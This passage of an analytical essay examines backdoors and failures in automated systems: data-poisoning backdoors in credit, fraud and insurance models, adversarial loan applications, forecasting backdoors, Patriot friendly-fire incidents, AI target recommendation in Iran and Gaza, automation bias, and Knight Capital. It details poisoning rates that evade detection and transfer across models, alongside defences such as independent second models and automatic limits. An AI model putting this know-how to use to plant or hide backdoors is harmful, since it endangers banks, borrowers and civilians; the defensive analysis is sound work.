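Defenders have a better chance against backdoors planted only through wrong labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor can't have a trigger rule that is easy to plant but too hard to reconstruct. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on language models, both attacker and defender could learn a trigger with a simple secret key, but neither did better than chance when the key made the rule cryptographically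 hard.

A bank would still need examples of triggered applications, which it is unlikely to have before an incident. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. It doesn't apply to the 2022 backdoors, where the supplier tampers with the random numbers or the model itself.

### Backdoors in credit and fraud data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model of tabular data (records with fixed fields such as age and income) without using cryptography. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned between 1 and 10 percent of the training records in five datasets, including card transactions and a bank's marketing records. They tested three neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The table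 gives some of their results for a trigger meant to make the model answer "fraud" on the card data and give the second of the two possible answers on the marketing data.

| Data | Model | Records poisoned | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | XGBoost | 1% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 95.2% |
| Marketing | Google AutoML | 2% | 86.2% | 87.9% | 97.0% |
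| Card transactions | XGBoost | 1% | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| Card transactions | Google AutoML | 2% | 99.95% | 99.97% | 100% |

The backdoors worked far better than TNO's attack on military vehicle detectors, with less poisoned data and hardly any loss of accuracy. Google's service gave no warning. Tajalli and colleagues attacked XGBoost with a trigger they had designed on a different kind of model, so an attacker may not need to know which kind of model the bank uses.

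The card results are weaker evidence about fraud than they seem. A thief would want a backdoor that makes fraudulent payments look legitimate. The researchers report success rates above 99.8 percent for this too, but a model with no backdoor would score about the same, because 99.8 percent of the transactions in the data are legitimate and the rates appear to include them. The backdoor does make legitimate payments look fraudulent, as the table shows, but this would mainly help someone who wanted to block other people's payments. Most of the fields in this dataset are also anonymised mathematical combinations of the original details, which no cardholder can fill in directly.

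Common defences did badly. A standard tool for spotting unusual records found none of the 520 poisoned ones in a census dataset. Removing 90 percent of the neurons in certain layers and then fine-tuning cut attack success on the card data to 0.15 percent for one network, but only to 91 percent for another. Retraining after a shift in the data greatly weakened the backdoor in one type of network, but much less in another. Banks already retrain models as their customers change, so some backdoors might fade without anyone noticing them.

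The attacker in the main experiments could see the whole training set. When the attacker could see only a tenth of it, the attack still worked almost perfectly on the card data, but its success rate on the smaller marketing dataset fell to between 52 and 83 percent. The two answers in that dataset are about equally common, so a 52 percent success rate means the attack had almost no effect.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, tried something closer to an insider's attack in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. They added up to 30 false records to about 11,000 used to train models that predict health insurance claims. A single false record halved the predicted claims for a customer with exactly the same details, and the models' overall error hardly changed. This happens partly because the models memorise that one customer, and the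 researchers acknowledge that their attack blurs the line between a backdoor and ordinary poisoning. The attacks worked poorly on models that detect vehicle insurance fraud.

Kühlem and colleagues also list practical obstacles. Routine data cleaning may delete duplicate records or drop the field that carries the trigger. The false records have to look realistic, and applicants can't freely change their age or medical history to match them. A dishonest branch or broker could overcome some of these obstacles by entering the false records and later bringing in customers who match them.

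### Changing the application instead of the model

Applicants can also try to fool an untampered model, as people do with adversarial patches. The difficulty is that a financial record has to make sense. A loan's monthly instalment, for example, follows from the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1 percent a month over 36 months costs about $332 a month. If an attack changes only the monthly payment, to $300, a simple arithmetic check will reject the record before it reaches the model.

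Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. When they ignored the rules for a valid record and discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of only 3.7 altered records both changed the prediction and made sense. When they built the instalment formula into the attack and changed only fields that a borrower can influence, such as income or loan purpose, the average rose to 2,832.3. The count includes changes to the prediction in either direction, so some would hurt the borrower. Even so, a bank that tested its model with the first method would have thought it almost immune to such attacks.

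In data about online card fraud, however, the number of records on which the attack succeeded fell from 93.7 to 4.3 when it could change only the fields a fraudster controls, because the model relied heavily on the other fields. A bank can therefore protect a model by basing it on information that applicants can't edit, such as credit bureau records.

Training on manipulated examples also helped. Zeng, Bi and colleagues measured how well the loan model ranked defaulting borrowers above the rest, on a scale where random ranking would score about 0.20. The model scored 0.31 on honest applications and 0.11 under attack. After this training, it scored 0.32 under attack. Clipping extreme values, a defence that needs less computation, made no difference.

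These attacks assume full knowledge of the model. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that altered card transactions designed to fool one kind of model can also fool others, so a fraudster without that knowledge might be able to design them on a substitute model.

### Forecasts and trading programs

A forecasting model predicts a series of numbers, such as cash withdrawals over the next week, instead of choosing between yes and no. A pattern in the recent data triggers the backdoor, which makes the forecast follow a shape the attacker has chosen. *BACKTIME* (2024), an early attack, worked on five real-world datasets but could influence only the next 12 steps of a forecast. *BadTime* (2025) extended this to 720 steps, which is 12 hours instead of 12 minutes if each step is one minute.

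Newer attacks can also delay the effect. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker chooses when the false part of the forecast appears. On weather data, the forecasts missed the attacker's intended shape by an average of 3.48, compared with 23.22 for *BACKTIME*. A delay would make it harder for staff to connect a bad forecast with its trigger. *Mind the Intention* (2026) considers the damage when a power grid operator acts on a manipulated forecast, but evidence from banks or markets is lacking.

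The main experiments on trading programs are older and involve manipulated inputs, not backdoors. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to the market data reaching a trading program, worked out in advance, could fool three prediction models on real stock data. But an attacker who can alter incoming data has already broken into a system and may have easier ways to make money.

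*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) assumes an attacker who places real orders to mislead other programs. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, but the orders cost money if someone accepts them, and they stay visible and affect later prices. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) found that such orders could harm other participants in a simplified simulated market. Placing orders to deceive other traders is already illegal in many countries, and human traders did it long before anyone used machine learning. A backdoor could make the deception cheaper if a small, harmless-looking order were enough to trigger it, but none of these experiments tested that.

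### How realistic is the dishonest supplier?

A supplier who keeps a copy of the loan model may not need a backdoor. The supplier could use the copy to calculate profitable changes to applications in the way that Zeng, Bi and colleagues did, and the model would contain no backdoor for a scanner to find. A backdoor becomes more useful if the bank insists on a model trained to resist such changes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a supplier can deliver a model that seems to resist them but still lets the supplier change its decisions with a secret key.

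The business is risky because any customer could report it, and a supplier with a legitimate contract has a lot to lose. Criminals have simpler options, such as stealing card details or lying about income. Zeng, Bi and colleagues cite worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024 but don't suggest that backdoors were involved. A broker or an insider at the bank seems a more plausible attacker than a supplier with cryptographic expertise, because either can influence the training data, and a few dozen false records are easier to explain away than a rigged model.

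If a supplier did use a backdoor to sell loan approvals, the bank would be slow to notice. Suppose the bank approves 5,000 loans of $15,000 a month, and 250 of them normally default. The supplier sells 20 approvals a month, and each buyer makes six monthly payments before stopping. By the time the first buyers stop paying, the bank has lent about $1.8 million to buyers. Defaults then rise from 250 to 270 a month, which managers could easily blame on the economy. A trading model can lose a fortune in minutes, as Knight Capital's program did, but with the loan model, nearly all of the delay in responding would come before anyone noticed the fraud.

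Accuracy tests won't shorten that delay, whatever validation supervisors expect for a bought model. The bank could instead train a simple second model on its own records and have staff review every loan that the supplier's model approves and the second one rejects. The supplier's key doesn't work on the second model, so it should reject many of the approvals obtained with the key. If it rejects 5 percent of all approvals, staff have 250 applications a month to review, which they can do before the bank pays out any money.

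## Patriot missiles in 2003 and AI target recommendations today

US Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The causes included a broken transponder, overly broad software settings and, by one account, radar interference. Backdoors were not involved, but the losses show how operators respond when an automated weapon system gives a confident wrong answer, and a triggered backdoor would put them in much the same position.

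A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, an arrangement known as having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is only "on the loop". An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

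### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a working transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

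The Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado matched those criteria. The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a failed transponder.

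All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted identification code as well as the encrypted one. The unencrypted code might have saved this aircraft, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

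The software gave the missing reply too much weight as evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that describes one reason: in earlier tests, too many queries had overloaded the transponders.

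If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

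### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported the same thing and concluded that it was itself the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three teams "increasingly confident". Two Patriot missiles then destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

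Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only meant to prepare for one. He ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", but he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. The precaution had given him a chance to prevent a launch, but only if he knew what the system would do next.

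The two accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command said the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and hit it.

If Hawley is right, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose each battery reports a false missile once in 100 alerts. If their errors have unrelated causes, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 alerts. If the same interference affects both, they may both be wrong about once in 100, and the second report makes operators more confident even though it gives them no new evidence.

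An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

### How long a crew would have needed

Because each loss was a single irreversible act, the useful comparison is between the response time and the time left before impact:

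time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until impact

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to act, not counting the few extra seconds in which they could have aborted the missile. In an example with invented times, the crew doubts the symbol at once and calls headquarters. Getting through by relay takes 25 seconds, headquarters needs 30 to compare the track with its flight plans, and the reply takes 10. The answer arrives after 65 seconds, which is too late. A direct link that saved 20 seconds would leave 15 to spare, so missing equipment can matter as much as anyone's judgement. The real crew did not come to doubt the symbol in the time they had.

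Doubt would have been reasonable. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, and two of these, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot batteries shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But they engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and when real targets are that rare, even a small error rate produces a large share of false alarms. The same is true of the scanners for backdoored models.

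Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had revealed misclassified tracks, but this information was never included in crew training. An Army board criticised that training for its "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control positions. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even an experienced person would have found it hard, because it consisted mostly of watching a system that worked.

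After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission for each shot, and getting it often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. The restriction avoided friendly fire, but Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Army added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

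The US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and nearly hit another. The ship had misidentified a friendly jet as a cruise missile, according to Air Force Times (2025). The carrier group first saw signs of serious trouble when its legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, where the supposed missile had been, and someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

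A backdoor could be harder to catch than any of these errors. The Tornado's classification would probably have corrected itself within moments, but a backdoored system can keep giving the same wrong answer for as long as the trigger stays in view. Waiting would then produce no new evidence.

### Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

A decision-support system gives people more control in principle, since a person approves each strike. The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Vision of Humanity, machine-learning models first classify objects in incoming data and attach a confidence score to each detection. Once someone has formally identified a target, the system recommends weapons and ranks the ways to strike it. An officer then authorises the strike or sends the proposal up for further approval.

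The best-known figures come from the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

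These figures are counts of strikes, so they don't show how many targets Maven recommended or how many of those people rejected. The Jerusalem Post, citing a US newspaper report, says that Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates during the planning.

They also do not show how long each review took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and planners may have approved some long before the war. If 100 people split the targets and each worked 12 hours, they could spend 72 minutes on each one, while ten people could spend about seven. The US has not published the number of reviewers.

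Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds. RUSI, a British defence think tank, quotes him and argues that this speed-up compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". Cooper was talking about processes in general, so his remark doesn't measure review time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

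On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab. The Arms Control Association puts the death toll at more than 170, mostly pupils, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Al-Monitor, citing media reports, says the school building was once part of a military complex. This is consistent with an out-of-date record but doesn't establish the cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision.

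Both could be true, since approving a recommendation is a human decision. No public evidence suggests a backdoor. But in late October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved. If a backdoor caused such a strike, outsiders might wait just as long to learn whether the software, an old database or a person had been at fault.

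Review times have been reported for Gaza, but Israel disputes the account they come from. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender, an Israeli system, among deployed military AI. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

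The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Confirming that a target is male also provides almost no evidence that he is a militant, so spending longer on the same check would hardly have helped.

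In Ukraine, much of the publicly known AI is in the weapons themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Russia's Lancet, a widely used loitering munition that reportedly can find targets on its own, and list Ukraine's Saker Scout drone as deployed. These sources don't report how many targets AI recommended in Ukraine or how long people spent reviewing them, so Ukraine can't be compared with Iran or Gaza.

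### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Hawley uses the term for the Patriot crews, but a battlefield accident, unlike an experiment, doesn't show what the same people would have done without the machine.

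The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in 1999 in which students performed a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

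Students in a simulator don't represent trained officers well. A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues is a closer comparison. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
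| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the original image, so access to the raw evidence doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will judge it independently. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Part of the gap may come from differences between the images, and choosing among mammogram categories is subtler than telling a tank from a bus. The figures therefore can't predict how often an officer would approve a wrong target.

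Design and policy can make the bias worse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a study of pilots that interface design contributes to the problem even among highly trained users. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, raises the further concern that software that merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation gives people less reason to check each step.

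### Tracing a backdoor through a target list

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list backdoors as one way these systems might fail, and give the example of a model that targets allied forces when a trigger appears. The detector experiment at TNO showed how a wrong label might enter a targeting process, and a decision-support system can make that label seem confirmed.

Suppose a backdoored detector labels buses as troop carriers whenever its trigger is in the image. Twelve buses are waiting at a depot to evacuate civilians, and the trigger is in view.

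1. The detector reports 12 troop carriers with high confidence.
2. Another program searches for related intelligence and finds an intercepted call about "moving everyone tonight". The call was about the evacuation, but it also fits a troop movement.
3. A third program estimates civilian casualties. It relies on the detector's labels, so it assumes that the vehicles contain soldiers and gives a low number.
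4. A language model writes a summary, and the system puts the depot near the top of the target list.

The reviewer sees a label, a confidence score, an intercept, a low casualty estimate and a clear summary. These are consistent with each other because one wrong label shaped how the system interpreted everything else. The Patriot teams had at least received reports from two radars. The reviewer's five apparent pieces of evidence all derive from one detector and an ambiguous phone call.

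More review time doesn't necessarily help. If the system recommends 400 targets a day and 20 people each spend eight hours reviewing them, each target gets 24 minutes, 72 times as long as the officer in the +972 report said he spent. A reviewer who uses the 24 minutes to reread the summary will still find nothing wrong. Two minutes with the original image might be enough, especially if the software hides the label until the reviewer has written down what the image shows. Hiding the label matters because the radiologists saw the AI's category before giving their own.

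Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. This would probably catch some errors, but if each reviewer sees the same label and summary, later reviews may add little. The money might be better spent on different evidence, such as a record of planned evacuations, an observer near the depot, or a thermal camera whose images go to a separately developed model. A lack of contrary evidence should not count as confirmation, as it did when the Patriot software received no signal from the Tornado's transponder.

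A second detector from a different supplier could check every image. If it disagreed with the first on 5 percent of the 400 daily targets, staff would have 20 disagreements a day to resolve. At 24 minutes each, these would fill one reviewer's eight-hour shift. The check works only if the detectors don't share a pretrained model.

### Targets that never reach the list

If a backdoor hides a class of objects, as in the earlier example of the hidden tank, reviewers never see a recommendation to approve or reject, so slowing the reviews down would not help.

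Staff could check a random sample of images in which the detector found nothing. If five of 10,000 such images a day contain a hidden rocket launcher, someone who examines 200 of them has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing at least one. Over a week, the chance rises to about 50 percent, if the examiner recognises every launcher. That is slow, but without the sample, the first sign that the detector is missing launchers might be a rocket attack. A second detector could check all 10,000 images within hours and would have a much better chance of finding a launcher, unless the trigger fooled it too.

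Response time matters again when a system repeats a mistake. Suppose the backdoor that relabels buses causes four wrong strikes a day. If staff need three days to notice a pattern in the damage reports, half a day to decide what to do and half a day to stop using the system, there will be 16 wrong strikes. If they compared each strike with independent images the same day and noticed the pattern after one day, there would be eight.

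In a real war, commanders may take much longer to decide whether to switch off the system. They would lose the speed their plans depend on, and they may have no proof of sabotage. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a hypothetical AI-assisted strike on friendly forces and predicts that allies would demand a halt to joint operations. It calls such a pause in a fast-moving war "a strategic defeat". That risk would give commanders a strong reason to look for a harmless explanation first.

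An automatic limit could give people time to intervene. For example, if a type of vehicle suddenly became much more common on the target list, the software could block all strikes on that type until a person had checked the original images. An attacker could still stay below the limit by using the trigger sparingly.

### The case against slower targeting

Supporters of these systems can reply that people make terrible mistakes without AI advice. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, senior staff didn't check, and the captain ordered the launch about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's automated combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, so more trust in the display might have saved the airliner.

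Slower, human-led targeting can fail too. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. This was before the Pentagon set up Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System grew, in 2017. A target can also move or fire first while people deliberate. Hawley criticises Patriot but still thinks highly automated operation is necessary against a large missile attack, because operators who insisted on controlling each step would be overwhelmed.

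The 2003 record partly supports him. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. If the crews had needed permission for every shot, they might have spared the two aircraft but might also have let some of the missiles through.

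It doesn't follow that AI has made targeting more accurate. Shabibi found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose after Maven was introduced. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. A fair test would compare the error rates of people with and without AI advice on similar targets, but armed forces have not published such a comparison for Iran or Gaza.

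Even if AI advice reduced ordinary mistakes, a backdoor could add more errors than the advice prevents. Suppose human-only targeting is wrong in 5 percent of cases and AI-assisted targeting in 3 percent. On 1,000 targets, the AI prevents about 20 errors. But if an enemy can trigger a backdoor on 50 of those targets, and reviewers catch half of the resulting errors, the total rises to about 54, compared with 50 without the AI. The enemy can also choose where and when the extra errors occur, and could save them for the day of an offensive.

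An army that suspects a backdoor may want to return temporarily to manual targeting, which will work only if enough people can still do it. Hawley found that operators who mostly monitor an automated system lose their skills, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations may erode targeting skills in the same way. Regular exercises without the software would preserve these skills and show how many targets staff can properly check in a day on their own.

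## Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

Neither of the two best-known failures of automated trading was an attack through an AI backdoor. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after old code on one of its servers started running by mistake. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another.

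Knight's accident is the closest real parallel to a backdoor, because a particular setting on incoming orders activated code that had been dormant for years. The flash crash is better evidence about automatic limits, because trading paused automatically for five seconds at the bottom of the fall, before any person could have decided to pause it.

### The code Knight left behind

Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the accident, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

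In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left it on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent was filled if it ran.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, to activate the new code. Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

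The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the malfunction, although the final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed these positions.

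### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault, but these servers still had Power Peg on them, and the flagged orders that kept arriving now activated it on all eight servers. If Knight's orders were spread evenly, the share that reached the faulty code rose from one in eight to all. The SEC doesn't give the actual split or the time of the attempted repair.

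A bank that suspects a backdoor in its newest model could make a similar mistake by going back to the previous version. That would not remove the backdoor if both versions came from the same compromised pretrained model. If the update had added a filter that happened to block the trigger, going back would also remove that protection.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The SEC's order doesn't divide the 45 minutes into stages, but it suggests that staff took much less time to notice the symptoms than to work out what to do. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when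 trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, they tried to diagnose the fault first. Suppose they took five minutes to notice the problem, 35 to decide what to do and five to stop the system. At $10 million a minute, the delay in deciding would account for $350 million. A rule that let them disconnect the router two minutes after noticing a problem, whatever the cause, would have reduced the total loss from $450 million to $120 million. Disconnecting it would also have disrupted customers' pending orders, and SMARS handled at least 1 percent of US share trading.

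An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have taken effect in under a second. Even if the positions had initially grown a hundred times more slowly, the limit would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half. However, a limit that low might sometimes have stopped legitimate trades in the same account.

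Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for the 2012 accident.

Power Peg was easier to find than a backdoor would be, because engineers could read its code and 97 emails mentioned it by name. Finding the cause could take far longer with a backdoored model, so a limit that works before anyone knows the cause would matter even more.

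### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

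Markets were already falling because of the European debt crisis, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had dropped by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

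| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale begins |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls by a further 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices stabilise and the E-Mini soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The sale ends |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

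High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. Let X be the number of contracts that change hands each minute for unrelated reasons, and let m be the number of times that traders resell each contract from the program. Once the total volume V settles,

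V = X + 0.09 × V × (1 + m)

which gives

V = X / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + m))

Suppose the program's sales make up 9% of total trading volume, and trading unrelated to those sales is 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells the contracts it sells, the program sells about 990 a minute. If traders resell each one four times, it sells about 1,640 a minute, and if they resell each one nine times, it sells 9,000. None of the extra volume comes from investors who want to keep the contracts.

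In 14 seconds just before the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Unfilled buy orders had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

The five-second pause by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) gave buyers time to return. The fund company's program continued after the pause, selling about 40,000 more contracts in the next six minutes while prices rose. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but this was a single event, and prices might have risen anyway once they were low enough to attract buyers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee later said the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

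### When everyone's safety switch trips

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. The sudden fall had set off many of the automatic pauses in trading firms' own programs at about the same time. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to keep trading. Some firms withdrew from the market, and others traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

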